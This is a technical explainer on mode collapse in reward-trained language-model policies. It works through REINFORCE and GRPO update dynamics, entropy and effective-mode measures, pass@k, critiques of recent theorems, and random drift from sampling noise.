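# Mode collapse in policy-gradient training: the entropy bonus and the role of sampling noise

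## What is mode collapse in a policy trained by reward?

Mode collapse occurs when a model concentrates its outputs on far fewer kinds of answer than would earn comparable reward. It often appears in policy-gradient training, a family of reinforcement-learning methods that adjust a model so that outputs with high reward become more probable. It can occur because the update may, on average, favour outputs that are already likely. It can also result from random drift, because each update learns from a finite sample in which some outputs appear more often than others by luck. A common countermeasure is the entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that grows as the model spreads its probability over more outputs.

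In one puzzle from *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026), a language model is given a graph with six vertices, three of them already coloured. It must colour the other three with the colours 1, 2 and 3 so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour, and it replies with three digits. There are four valid replies: 113, 131, 313 and 331. If a model gave each of these a quarter of the time before training and always gave 113 afterwards, every reply would be correct both times, so its accuracy score would not change. Something close to this happened when d'Aliberti and colleagues tracked how Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight language model, answered a similar problem with six valid colourings over the course of training. Its accuracy rose, and a single colouring came to dominate its output.

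A mode is an output, or a group of outputs with the same strategy or meaning, that has a noticeable share of the probability. The boundaries between modes depend on the task. In another of these puzzles, the model must make 18 from 3, 6 and 9. The solutions 3 + 6 + 9 and 9 × 6 / 3 are different modes, but swapping the two sides of a sum doesn't create a new one. In a programming task, the model writes a one-line function that returns, for each of 18, 82, 91 and 93, a divisor other than 1 or the number itself. Two programs belong to the same mode if they return the same four divisors, so there are 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 modes. When d'Aliberti and colleagues drew the boundaries more coarsely, the results changed more on the programming task than on the other tasks.

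### The update

A policy is the probability distribution π from which a system samples its outputs. When the outputs form a finite list, the usual construction, which Lehmann (2024), in *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, gives each output *a* an adjustable score θ_a, its logit, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

π(a) = exp(θ_a) / Σ_b exp(θ_b)

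The log-ratio of two outputs, log(π(a)/π(b)), therefore equals the difference of their logits, θ_a − θ_b. A real language model generates an answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and all its answers share the same weights, so no complete answer has its own logit. Treating each complete answer as one option with one logit is a simplification that makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

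The basic policy-gradient method is REINFORCE, which *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) credits to a 1992 paper by Williams. The policy samples an output *a*, receives a reward *r*, and changes its logits by

Δθ = η(r − b)(e_a − π)

Here η is the learning rate, and e_a is a list with a 1 for the sampled output *a* and 0 everywhere else. The factor e_a − π is the gradient of log π(a), the direction in which the log-probability of *a* rises fastest. The baseline *b* is a reference value for the reward, and r − b is the advantage. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) uses an estimate of the average reward as the baseline. In the per-output form given in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024), the rule adds η(1 − π(a))(r − b) to the logit of the sampled output and subtracts ηπ(a′)(r − b) from the logit of every other output a′.

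The baseline does not change the average update. The mean of e_a over draws from π is π, so e_a − π has mean zero, and so does any constant multiple of it. A good baseline does reduce the variance of the updates.

In this example with invented probabilities, a policy produces output A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2. A and B are correct and earn 1; C is wrong and earns 0. The baseline is the average reward, 0.8. η is 1, which is large but makes the movement visible. If the policy samples A, the advantage is 0.2 and e_A − π is (0.5, −0.3, −0.2), so the logits change by 0.10, −0.06 and −0.04. Applying the softmax to the new logits gives the first row of the table; the other rows follow in the same way.

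| Sampled output | Advantage | Change in the logits of A, B, C | New probabilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | +0.2 | +0.10, −0.06, −0.04 | 0.538, 0.275, 0.187 |
| B (correct) | +0.2 | −0.10, +0.14, −0.04 | 0.457, 0.349, 0.194 |
| C (wrong) | −0.8 | +0.40, +0.24, −0.64 | 0.605, 0.309, 0.086 |

Answers A and B are equally correct, but when A is sampled, B loses probability, and a larger fraction of it than the wrong answer C does. If B had been sampled instead, A would have lost probability.

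Most of the language-model experiments on mode collapse use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a descendant of REINFORCE. DeepSeek introduced it in DeepSeekMath and, as *OR Else* (2026) recounts, later applied it at larger scale in DeepSeek-R1. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and computes each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. The group's mean serves as the baseline, so GRPO needs no separate network to estimate one. It clips the ratio of new to old probability to limit how far one batch can move the policy. The standard version also includes a KL penalty for departing from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this training.

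Suppose a group of eight answers to the colouring prompt contains 113 three times, 131 twice, 313 once and two wrong strings. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. The third copy of 113 gets the same advantage as the only 313, while 331 gets no direct support because it is not in the group. If all eight answers had been correct, every advantage would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the group.

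Dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of enlarging the advantages on prompts that the model nearly always or nearly never solves, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. A single success in a group of eight gets an advantage of +2.65. The variant Dr. GRPO, which d'Aliberti and colleagues used in many of their runs, omits the division, so the advantages in the colouring example would be +0.25 and −0.75.

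In all these examples a program decides whether an answer is correct, so the training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. With a reward of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, the expected reward on a prompt is the total probability of its correct answers. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) conclude in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that the objective is at its maximum once that total reaches 1, however the policy divides the probability among the correct answers. Giving 113 every time is optimal, and so is giving the four colourings equally often, or any mixture in between. The objective therefore neither requires nor penalises collapse. The optimal policy that a run reaches depends on the path its updates take.

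### Entropy and the effective number of modes

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads:

H(π) = −Σ_a π(a) log π(a)

With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. For the model that gives four colourings equally often, H = log 4 = 1.39 nats. If the model instead gives colouring 113 with probability 0.97 and each of the other three with probability 0.01, the first term contributes 0.030 and the other three together contribute 0.138, so H = 0.17 nats.

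The exponential of the entropy is easier to interpret than the entropy in nats. It gives an effective number of modes, which is exp(1.39) = 4 for the even spread and exp(0.17) = 1.18 for the lopsided one. An effective number of 4 means the policy is as spread out as it would be over four equally likely modes, however many modes have nonzero probability.

Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, apply this measure to correct answers only. They rescale the probabilities of the correct strategies to sum to 1, then take the exponential of the entropy of the resulting distribution. They call it correct-solution mode collapse when training makes this number substantially smaller by suppressing strategies that had a non-negligible probability at the start. They use an effective number because a softmax never brings a probability to exactly zero, so a plain count of the possible strategies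 would not fall.

The restriction to correct answers is necessary because three different changes lower a policy's entropy. The policy may stop giving wrong answers, settle on one wording for each solution, or lose strategies that used to work, and only the last of these is mode collapse.

An exact identity from Yu and colleagues shows how much of the entropy belongs to wrong answers. If *p* is the probability of a correct answer, then

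H(answer) = h(p) + (1 − p) · H(answer, given that it is wrong) + p · H(answer, given that it is correct)

where h(p) is the entropy of the bare outcome, right or wrong. Let an untrained policy spread 60% of its probability evenly over the four valid colourings and 40% evenly over eight wrong strings. The three terms are 0.673, 0.832 and 0.832, or 2.34 nats in all. Now let training remove every wrong string and leave the four colourings at 25% each. The entropy falls to 1.39 nats, a drop of almost a whole nat, while the effective number of correct modes is 4 before and 4 after. This is successful learning and nothing else.

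A second identity accounts for wording. The entropy of the correct answers equals the entropy of the strategies plus the average entropy of the wordings within a strategy. Suppose a model uses two proofs of a theorem equally often and phrases each in ten equally likely ways. Its entropy is log 20, or 3.00 nats. If it settles on one phrasing for each proof, the entropy falls to log 2, or 0.69, but the model still produces both proofs. If it keeps all ten phrasings and drops one proof, the entropy falls only to log 10, or 2.30. Entropy therefore falls more when the model loses only alternative phrasings than when it loses one of its two proofs.

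Measuring strategies is harder than measuring entropy. A checker that looks only at the final number will accept a right answer reached by faulty reasoning, so Yu and colleagues also required valid reasoning, using a judge model whose verdicts they checked against human labels. They then grouped the solutions by core strategy. Across six training methods and two sizes of Qwen2.5, the trained policies kept between 83.7% and 99.9% of their initial effective number of correct modes. That is a mild contraction, but it is based on a single seed per run (the seed fixes a run's random choices). D'Aliberti and colleagues found a much larger contraction on a programming task, where Qwen2.5-3B solved 73 of 128 held-out problems in more than one way before training and as few as 22 afterwards. The two teams used different tasks and different definitions of a mode, so it is hard to tell why their results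 differ.

### Per token, per answer, per strategy

"Policy entropy" can refer to three quantities. Training software usually logs the entropy per token, which measures the spread of the model's next-token distribution, averaged over the positions in an answer. The entropy per answer measures the spread of the distribution over complete answers and equals the expected sum of the token entropies in an answer. The entropy per strategy is used to calculate the effective number of modes.

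Two artificial cases show that average entropy per token can be a misleading measure of how many strategies a model uses. Suppose every answer is 100 tokens long, the first token commits the model to one of two equally likely strategies, and the other 99 tokens follow with certainty. The entropy per answer is log 2, or 0.69 nats, and the average per token is 0.007. A training log would show entropy near zero, although the model still uses both strategies. Now suppose the model has only one strategy but chooses between two equally likely synonyms at each of the 100 positions. The log would show 0.69 nats per token, which looks healthy, and the entropy per answer would be 69 nats, but the effective number of strategies would be 1.

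The first case is entropy collapse without mode collapse, and the second is the reverse, provided the model previously used more strategies. How often trained models resemble either case has to be measured.

### Pass@k

Because strategies are laborious to identify, many papers report pass@k instead: the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If *P* is the probability of a correct answer on a prompt, all *k* independent samples fail with probability (1 − P)^k, so

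pass@k = 1 − (1 − P)^k

Evaluators estimate pass@*k* for a prompt by sampling *n* ≥ *k* answers, counting the *c* correct ones, and computing 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces this estimator to the paper by Chen and colleagues that introduced OpenAI's Codex. A benchmark score is the average of these estimates over prompts.

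The formula depends only on *P*, not on how the policy divides *P* among different solutions. With P = 0.6, pass@8 is 0.999 whether the policy spreads the 0.6 evenly over four colourings or puts all of it on 113. The expected number of distinct correct answers in eight samples is 2.91 in the first case and 1.00 in the second. d'Aliberti and colleagues call that count distinct@k, but it also rises whenever the model becomes more accurate, so they prefer the probability that two correct answers to the same prompt belong to different modes. This probability is 0.75 for four equally likely colourings, 0 for a fully collapsed policy, and undefined for a prompt without correct answers.

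Researchers disagree about whether pass@k measures the diversity of correct solutions. Lochab and colleagues treat it as a measure of coverage over distinct correct solutions, and *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) links it to the ability to generate diverse correct answers, but *LUMOS* (2026) notes that it takes no account of their diversity. The formula shows that *LUMOS* is right for a single prompt. Over a whole benchmark, however, pass@k gives some indirect information about diversity. A model that solves every problem half the time has the same average accuracy as one that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, but the first has a pass@8 of 0.996 and the second has 0.5. A low score at large *k* can therefore show that a model has settled on a wrong answer to some problems, perhaps because it lost the strategy that would have solved them, though a high score is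 little evidence of how many strategies remain.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is an extreme example. d'Aliberti and colleagues sampled it eight times on each of 128 harder colouring problems. All 1,024 answers were correct, but the eight answers to each problem contained an average of only 1.16 distinct colourings. The team could test only the finished model, so they could not separate the effect of reward training from that of the other training stages.

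## Why does the expected update favour the output that is already ahead?

Because the objective is indifferent among correct answers, only the updates can favour one of them. A single update depends on which outputs the policy happened to sample. Averaging over all possible samples removes that luck and leaves the systematic push. REINFORCE samples output *a* with probability π_a, so the expected change in the logit of output *i* is the learning rate times

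Σ_a π_a (r_a − b)(1[a = i] − π_i) = π_i(r_i − J)

Here 1[a = i] is 1 when *a* is *i* and 0 otherwise, and J = Σ_a π_a r_a is the mean reward. The baseline *b* has dropped out. If the steps are small, training approximates a smooth motion,

dθ_i/dt = π_i(r_i − J)

where the time *t* is the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates. The right-hand side is the exact gradient of J.

The advantage r_i − J determines whether a logit rises or falls, and π_i multiplies its speed. Two outputs with the same reward have the same advantage, but the logit of the likelier one moves faster. A small change in the logit of a likely output shifts more probability than the same change in the logit of a rare one, so it does more for the mean reward, and the gradient puts more of the step there. Subtracting the equations for two outputs gives the motion of their log-ratio:

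d/dt log(π_i/π_j) = π_i(r_i − J) − π_j(r_j − J)

### Unequal rewards

If there are only two outputs, A and B, the log-ratio equation simplifies to

d/dt log(π_A/π_B) = 2π_Aπ_B(r_A − r_B)

The output with the higher reward gains probability at every moment, whatever the starting probabilities. The log-ratio of its probability to the other output's grows at a rate proportional to the reward gap and to the product of the two probabilities, so growth slows as one output takes over. With a reward gap of 0.5, the rate is 0.25 when the outputs are equally likely and about 0.01 when the split is 99:1. In the long run, the ratio itself grows roughly in proportion to time.

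With three outputs, the expected update can raise the probability of a worse output faster than that of a better one. Suppose the best output has reward 1 and probability 5%, the second-best has reward 0.9 and probability 45%, and a wrong output has reward 0 and probability 50%. The mean reward is 0.455. The best output's logit rises at 0.05 × 0.545 = 0.027 and the second-best's at 0.45 × 0.445 = 0.200, more than seven times as fast. Probability moves from the wrong output to both of the others, but more goes to the second-best because it is already more likely.

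The second-best output can't keep pulling ahead under the exact gradient. The mean reward cannot settle at 0.9, because the best output would still have an advantage of 0.1 there. But the best output may start to catch up late. If its probability has shrunk to 2% and the second-best holds nearly all the rest, it starts to catch up only when the wrong output's probability is below about 0.45%. Until then, the large gap between the two good outputs' probabilities outweighs the small gap between their rewards.

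### Two correct answers and one wrong one

Now let two answers earn 1 and a third earn 0. Write ε for the probability of the wrong answer, so J = 1 − ε. The log-ratio of the correct answers then follows

d/dt log(π_1/π_2) = ε(π_1 − π_2)

While the model still makes errors (ε > 0), the expected update increases the lead of the likelier correct answer. When ε is zero, it is zero however probability is split between the correct answers. Correct answers that are exactly tied stay tied under the expected update.

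The path has a closed form if we assume one independent logit per answer, a checker that never errs, and very small steps. This calculation is original to this report. Let w_i = exp(θ_i), and let W be the sum of the three weights, so that π_i = w_i/W. For each correct answer, the gradient makes 1/w_i fall at the rate ε/W. This rate is the same for both correct answers, so 1/w_2 − 1/w_1 stays constant. The expected logit changes add up to zero, so w_1w_2w_3 also stays constant.

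Suppose the two correct answers start with shares of 0.30 and 0.20 and the wrong one with 0.50, and that these shares are also the starting weights. The constant difference 1/w_2 − 1/w_1 is 5 − 3.333 = 1.667, and the constant product w_1w_2w_3 is 0.03. When w_1 reaches 1, 1/w_2 is 2.667, so w_2 = 0.375 and w_3 = 0.03/0.375 = 0.08. Dividing by the total, 1.455, gives shares of 68.7%, 25.8% and 5.5%. The split between the correct answers has moved from 60:40 to about 73:27. Setting w_1 to 3 and to 10 gives the last two rows of the table. The table's last column gives the time needed when the update divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the reward, as GRPO does.

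| Share of wrong answers | Split between correct answers | Effective number of correct modes | Training time | Training time with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60:40 | 1.96 | 0 | 0 |
| 5.5% | 73:27 | 1.80 | 15 | 5 |
| 0.57% | 86:14 | 1.51 | 110 | 16 |
| 0.05% | 95:5 | 1.23 | 1,090 | 50 |

Most of the collapse happens after accuracy is already high. As accuracy climbs from 50% to 94.5%, the effective number of correct modes falls only from 1.96 to 1.80. It then falls to 1.23 as accuracy gains the remaining 5.5 points. The less likely correct answer at first grows from 20% of all outputs to 26%, because both correct answers take probability from the wrong one. Its share shrinks later, even though its logit never falls, because the logit of the more likely correct answer rises faster.

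The errors never disappear in finite time, so the split keeps moving. Late in training, the minority answer's share is roughly 2.7√ε, so it halves when errors fall fourfold and goes to zero in the limit. A run that stops earlier keeps the split it has reached. If something else removed the last errors when the split was 73:27, the exact gradient would leave it there.

The size of the starting lead also matters a great deal. If the two correct answers start at 50.5:49.5, again with 50% errors, the split reaches 73:27 only when the error share has fallen to about 0.0007%. A fast collapse from a near tie therefore requires another source of imbalance, such as sampling noise.

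The same algebra applies to any number of answers. The reciprocal weights 1/w of the correct answers all fall at the same rate, and those of the wrong answers all rise at another. Subtracting the same amount from unequal positive numbers moves their ratio away from 1, while adding the same amount moves it towards 1. So the correct answer with the largest weight eventually takes all the probability, while the wrong answers approach equal shares of a shrinking total.

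### GRPO in the limit of large groups

In a very large group, GRPO divides by a standard deviation of √(ε(1 − ε)), which is the same for every answer. This scales all the logit changes by the same factor, so the policy follows the same path at a different speed. As errors become rare, the standard deviation shrinks and the policy moves faster, so it reaches the 95:5 split after a time of about 50, compared with 1,090 without normalisation. In this idealised setting, normalisation lets the late part of the collapse happen within an ordinary training run, but it doesn't cause the collapse.

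Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the same motion for GRPO. They group a model's completions into modes and give each mode an effective logit. If y_i is mode *i*'s share of the correct probability, their equation is

dy_i/dt = κ y_i (y_i − Σ_k y_k²)

The factor κ depends on the error share and is the same for all correct modes. The sum Σ_k y_k² is the probability that two independently sampled correct answers belong to the same mode. A mode gains if its share is above this sum and loses if it is below. For two modes at 60:40, the sum is 0.52, so only the leader gains. For three modes at 40:38:22, it is 0.353, so the leader and the runner-up both gain at first while the third loses, and then the leader pulls away from both. Wrong modes follow the same equation with the sign reversed, which spreads probability more evenly among them. Rad and colleagues call the result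 winner-take-all because the correct mode with the highest initial probability ends up with all the probability on correct answers.

The equation for the error share gives another reason why collapse and learning go together. Errors disappear at a rate proportional to Σ_k y_k² for the correct modes plus the corresponding sum for the wrong ones. If the wrong probability is spread thinly over very many strings, a policy with one correct mode reduces its errors twice as fast as a policy with the same error share that splits its correct answers evenly between two modes.

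An unreliable checker slows this motion without redirecting it, as long as it passes correct answers more often than wrong ones. Rad and colleagues corrupted the rewards while training Qwen2.5-3B on Python programming. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when the checker met that condition and fell when it passed wrong answers more often. This supports their equation for the error share, but accuracy doesn't measure how the model divides its probability among correct programs. They also calculate that GRPO's clipping leaves the main part of the motion unchanged when the steps are small relative to the clipping limits.

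Lochab and colleagues obtain the push in discrete steps. For two correct answers with probabilities π_1 > π_2 and groups of *K* samples, they give the expected change in the log-ratio as

ηA⁺K(π_1 − π_2)

where A⁺ is the advantage that GRPO assigns to each correct answer. They infer that the log-ratio diverges at an accelerating speed, since the gap π_1 − π_2 widens as training goes on. That would follow if A⁺ stayed fixed, but in a large group A⁺ = √(ε/(1 − ε)), which shrinks as the model improves. Over the four rows of the table, A⁺ falls from 1 to 0.24, 0.076 and 0.022. The product A⁺(π_1 − π_2) goes from 0.100 to 0.104, 0.054 and 0.020, so the push hardly grows before it fades.

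The claim that the expected update favours the more likely answer is better supported than the claim that this push accelerates. The proof treats A⁺ as a constant, although it varies from group to group. But A⁺ depends only on how many samples in the group are correct, and for any given number of correct samples, the more likely answer supplies more of them on average. The expected change therefore still favours that answer in both small and large groups.

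Lochab and colleagues also ran GRPO on a softmax policy with 20 outputs, three of them correct. They started the correct outputs in the ratio 4:2:1 or 1.5:1.2:1 and trained for 300 steps with five seeds each. In all ten runs, the correct output that started ahead finished ahead, while the total correct probability stayed high. The entropy among correct outputs ended at about 16% of its maximum from the 4:2:1 start and 32% from the 1.5:1.2:1 start. The effective number of modes fell from 2.60 to about 1.19 in the first case and from 2.96 to about 1.42 in the second. The larger lead produced the deeper collapse, as the equations predict. These runs used sampled updates, so noise also affected the results, but if it had dominated, the initial leader would not have finished ahead every time.

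### A gradient that keeps the split at 60:40

In the natural policy gradient, the size of a step is measured by how much the output distribution changes, rather than by how far the logits move as in the ordinary gradient. Adding or removing a given amount of probability therefore counts as a larger change for a rare output than for a common one. This cancels the extra influence of likely outputs on the step.

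In symbols, the ordinary gradient is F**r**, where **r** is the list of rewards and F is the matrix with entries π_i(1[i = j] − π_j). The natural gradient multiplies by an inverse of F, which leaves **r** itself, apart from a constant that has no effect on a softmax. The motion becomes

dθ_i/dt = r_i, and hence d/dt log(π_i/π_j) = r_i − r_j

Equal rewards now produce exactly zero change in the ratio between two outputs. In the example, the weights of both correct answers grow by the same factor while the wrong answer's weight does not change, so the shares of 0.30 and 0.20 keep their ratio. The split is still 60:40 when errors have fallen to 0.05%, and further training does not change it.

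Written in terms of probabilities, this motion is the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, dπ_i/dt = π_i(r_i − J), in which a type grows when its fitness exceeds the population's average. Under the ordinary gradient, π_i(r_i − J) is instead the speed of a logit, and converting logits to probabilities applies F a second time. Rad and colleagues compare the two flows, with F squared in theirs for GRPO and F once in the replicator flow. They show that the replicator flow also arises if each update maximises the expected advantage minus a KL penalty for leaving the previous step's policy. That update multiplies each probability by exp(ηA_i), where A_i is the answer's advantage, and rescales. Two correct answers get the same factor, so the split between them is preserved even with large steps. The KL penalty in standard GRPO instead refers to a fixed reference policy.

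Published results on GRPO appear to contradict each other because they use different gradients. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, find that GRPO is neutral among correct answers, meaning that it preserves their relative probabilities but does not protect them from random drift. Lochab and colleagues and Rad and colleagues find that GRPO amplifies the answer that is already ahead. Both findings are correct for the flows they are based on. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar model training as a replicator flow on the probabilities, so GRPO's equal advantages for equally correct answers cancel. The other two teams follow the ordinary gradient on the logits, where a factor of π_i remains.

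Neither model shows what happens in a language model, where answers share weights and the optimiser rescales the gradient separately for each weight. The neutral result may not hold for standard GRPO training, which does not apply the exact natural gradient. The winner-take-all result depends on each mode having its own logit.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar contrast GRPO with two other training methods. STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner, samples solutions, keeps the correct ones and trains the model on them. For two correct answers *a* and *b*, they derive

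d/dt log(p_a/p_b) = (p_a − p_b)/ρ

where ρ is the total probability of correct answers. The leader therefore takes everything. DPO, or Direct Preference Optimization, learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. There they find that the likelier of two correct answers has the lower score, so the log-ratio shrinks and the split moves from 60:40 towards 50:50. Their predictions are thus collapse for STaR, neutrality for GRPO and equalisation for DPO.

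The contrast between STaR and GRPO owes much to how they model each method. Their score for STaR already contains the answer's probability, and the replicator equation multiplies by that probability again; their GRPO advantages contain no such factor. Treating both methods alike removes the difference. With one logit per answer, the ordinary gradient of the log-likelihood of STaR's kept answers gives

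d/dt log(p_a/p_b) = (p_a − p_b)(1 − ρ)/ρ

STaR's expected update is the REINFORCE update divided by the accuracy ρ, so the two methods follow the same path at different speeds. In both, the push towards the leading output disappears when the model stops making errors. Under the natural gradient, neither method favours the output that is already ahead. A 60:40 split between correct outputs would also stay at 60:40 if each round of STaR trained until the model exactly reproduced the proportions of the kept answers.

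### How far does the collapse theorem reach?

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, make the strongest claim about the systematic push. They argue in this ICML paper that collapse follows from maximising expected reward itself, whatever the exploration strategy, entropy regularisation or optimisation algorithm. Their Theorem 3.1 gives the log-ratio equation for the exact gradient:

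d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

where a_i is the advantage r_i − J. The proof is sound, and the equation is the one from which the 60:40 example starts. Several of the conclusions that Sinha and colleagues draw from it are too strong.

The abstract describes the log-ratio of two outcomes as evolving linearly in their reward difference, but the theorem's equation does not have this form. In the earlier example with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, the best output loses ground to the second-best despite a reward advantage of 0.1. The linear form holds under the natural gradient, where the log-ratio grows at the rate r_i − r_j and two equally correct answers therefore keep their ratio. Under the theorem's equation, the answer that is already ahead extends its lead.

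Sinha and colleagues argue that collapse does not require unequal rewards, because the likelier of two equally rewarded outcomes still receives the larger update. This holds only while the policy sometimes produces an outcome with a lower reward, a condition missing from their argument that collapse is inevitable. If every outcome earns the same reward, every advantage is zero, and so is the right-hand side of the theorem. A policy that splits 90:10 between two correct answers and never errs therefore stays at 90:10.

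The claim of exponential divergence also fails, because it requires a constant gap between p_i a_i and p_j a_j, and the advantages shrink as the mean reward approaches its maximum. In the 60:40 example, the ratio of the two correct answers eventually grows like the square root of time. The answer that starts ahead still dominates in the limit, as Sinha and colleagues say, but much more slowly than it would under exponential divergence. The result also depends on the optimisation algorithm, since the natural gradient maximises the same objective and preserves the split. The theorem doesn't cover entropy bonuses, because it assumes that the objective is expected reward alone.

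One experiment tests whether a head start decides the winner. In a small grid world, 35 paths lead to outcome A and 7 to outcome B, and both outcomes earn the same reward. GRPO with entropy regularisation found both early in training, yet nearly all its samples ended at A, so a failure to discover B can't explain the collapse. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect that the theorem describes, because the run learned from samples. If each path had its own logit and all 42 started equally likely, the exact gradient would raise their probabilities equally and preserve the 5:1 ratio. The collapse must therefore have come from parameters that the paths share, from unequal starting probabilities, or from sampling.

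The same issue arises when the theory is applied to strategies. Suppose a model solves a problem by strategy A 30% of the time, using 30 different wordings with 1% each, and by strategy B 20% of the time, always in the same words. The other 50% of the time, it gives the same wrong answer. If each wording has its own logit, B's single wording is 20 times as likely as any of A's, so the exact gradient favours B. By the time errors have fallen to about 2%, the split between A and B has gone from 60:40 to 24:76. If each strategy has one logit, the gradient favours A instead, and the probabilities follow the path in the table.

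Lochab et al. and Rad et al. both treat a whole strategy as a single option, which is reasonable if training on one wording of a strategy raises the probability of its other wordings about equally. To the extent that the model learns each wording separately, the output that is already ahead may be the wording most likely to be sampled again rather than the most common strategy.

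## Can sampling noise alone choose between equally good outputs?

Under the expected update, two equally good outputs that start with equal probabilities stay equally likely, but an actual run learns from only a handful of samples. If a policy gives outputs A and B probability 0.5 each and draws a batch of eight, it gets exactly four of each in 27% of batches. The other 73% contain more of one output by chance, with a 5–3 split in 44% of batches and a wider split in 29%. Lochab and colleagues prove more generally that when several correct outputs are equally likely, a batch is never certain to contain the same number of each, and it cannot do so if the number of outputs doesn't divide the batch size. For nine samples over three outputs, the chance of an even batch is 8.5%.

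An uneven batch is not yet a collapse, because the next batch may contain more of the other output. Whether the imbalances cancel out or become permanent depends on how the update changes the policy in response to each sample.

### The log-ratio as a fair game

Let both outputs earn the same constant reward r, and let the policy learn from one sample at a time without a baseline. Calculations in this section that name no source are original to this report and assume one independent logit per output. Write p for the probability of A. If the policy samples A, REINFORCE raises A's logit by ηr(1 − p) and lowers B's by the same amount, so the log-ratio log(p/(1 − p)) rises by 2ηr(1 − p). If the policy samples B, the log-ratio falls by 2ηrp. The mean and variance of the change are

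mean = p · 2ηr(1 − p) − (1 − p) · 2ηrp = 0

variance = p · [2ηr(1 − p)]² + (1 − p) · [2ηrp]² = 4η²r²p(1 − p)

The log-ratio has no tendency to rise or fall on average, but individual updates still move it. With η = 0.1 and r = 1, the first update shifts it up or down by 0.1. After 100 updates it is typically almost 1 away from zero, which corresponds to a split of about 73:27, even though every sampled output was correct and received the same reward.

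The factor p(1 − p) makes the noise fade as one output takes over. At 50:50 the variance per update is 0.01, and at 99:1 it is 0.0004. A run therefore moves quickly through the middle and slowly near the extremes. For small steps, the mean number of updates before a tied run first reaches a log-ratio of L in either direction is

(L²/2 + cosh L − 1) / (η²r²)

where cosh L = (e^L + e^(−L))/2.

| Split reached, in favour of either output | Mean number of updates (η = 0.1, r = 1) |
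|---|---|
| 90:10 | 600 |
| 99:1 | 5,900 |
| 99.9:0.1 | 52,000 |

Even so, the run never settles permanently. A process with bounded steps and zero expected change at each step either converges to a finite value or swings without limit in both directions. The log-ratio can't converge, because at any fixed split the policy keeps sampling both outputs, and those samples keep moving the log-ratio by amounts that don't shrink. Each output therefore becomes the more probable one infinitely often.

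The returns become very rare, though. From a split of 99:1, a fair game is about as likely to return to 50:50 as to double its log-ratio and reach 9,801:1. A tied run needs about half a million updates on average to reach 9,801:1. So a run of ordinary length that reaches 99:1 will usually look collapsed until it ends, and an experimenter who saw only the final policy could not tell this temporary state from a permanent one.

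### Moving the probabilities instead of the logits

A slightly different rule does settle. It moves the probabilities themselves a fraction η of the way towards the sampled output:

p → p + η(e_a − p)

Here p is the whole list of probabilities. With two outputs, the probability of A rises by η(1 − p) when the policy samples A and falls by ηp when it samples B. The mean change is again zero, this time in the probability itself, and the variance is η²p(1 − p). Since the mean of p stays constant while its variance grows, the expected value of p(1 − p) must fall:

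E[p′(1 − p′)] = p(1 − p) − η²p(1 − p) = (1 − η²) p(1 − p)

where p′ is the probability after the update. At η = 0.1, the expected p(1 − p) shrinks by 1% per update and halves about every 69 updates. It goes to zero, so p must end at 0 or 1. Because the mean of p never changes, A wins with a probability equal to its initial share. Tied outputs each win half the time, and a 60:40 leader wins 60% of the time. The same factor applies to any number of outputs, where it multiplies the chance that two independent samples differ.

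Under the softmax rule, an initial lead matters less. From a 60:40 split, the leading output is the first to reach 99% probability in about 54% of runs, and this share approaches 50% as the threshold is raised from 99% towards 100%.

The two rules differ in how fast they reduce the probability of an output that the policy has stopped sampling. Under the direct rule with η = 0.1, the output loses a tenth of its probability at every update. Its chances of being sampled at later updates form a geometric series with a finite sum, so it may never appear again. An output that starts from a 1% share never returns in about 90% of runs. Under the softmax rule, the odds against the output grow by only about 2ηr per update, so its probability declines roughly like one over the number of updates. Those probabilities sum to infinity, so the policy is certain to sample the output again eventually. From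 a 1% share, this happens within 500 updates in about 97% of runs, and each such sample cuts the leader's log-ratio by about 0.2.

### Gene pools and urns

The direct rule closely resembles genetic drift, the random change of gene frequencies in a finite population. Crutchfield and Whalen (2018), in *Structural Drift*, review the standard description of drift, the Wright–Fisher model. In this model, each generation draws its gene copies at random, with replacement, from the previous one. They compare this to flipping a biased coin many times and then resetting its bias to the observed fraction of heads. In a population of N individuals with two gene copies each, a variant with frequency p has an average change in frequency of zero per generation, with variance p(1 − p)/(2N). Although neither variant has an advantage, one eventually reaches fixation, meaning that every individual carries only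 that variant.

Matching the variances shows that the learning rule, at η = 0.1 with one sample per update, drifts like a population of 100 gene copies. Crutchfield and Whalen give Kimura and Ohta's formula for the mean time to fixation. For a variant that starts at 50% and eventually takes over, the mean is 4N log 2 generations, or 139 generations for 100 copies (N = 50).

The correspondence is exact for a training loop that samples a batch and then refits the policy until it reproduces the batch's proportions, as the idealised version of STaR described earlier does. If each round keeps eight answers, the chance that two sampled answers differ falls by an eighth per round on average, so it halves in about five rounds.

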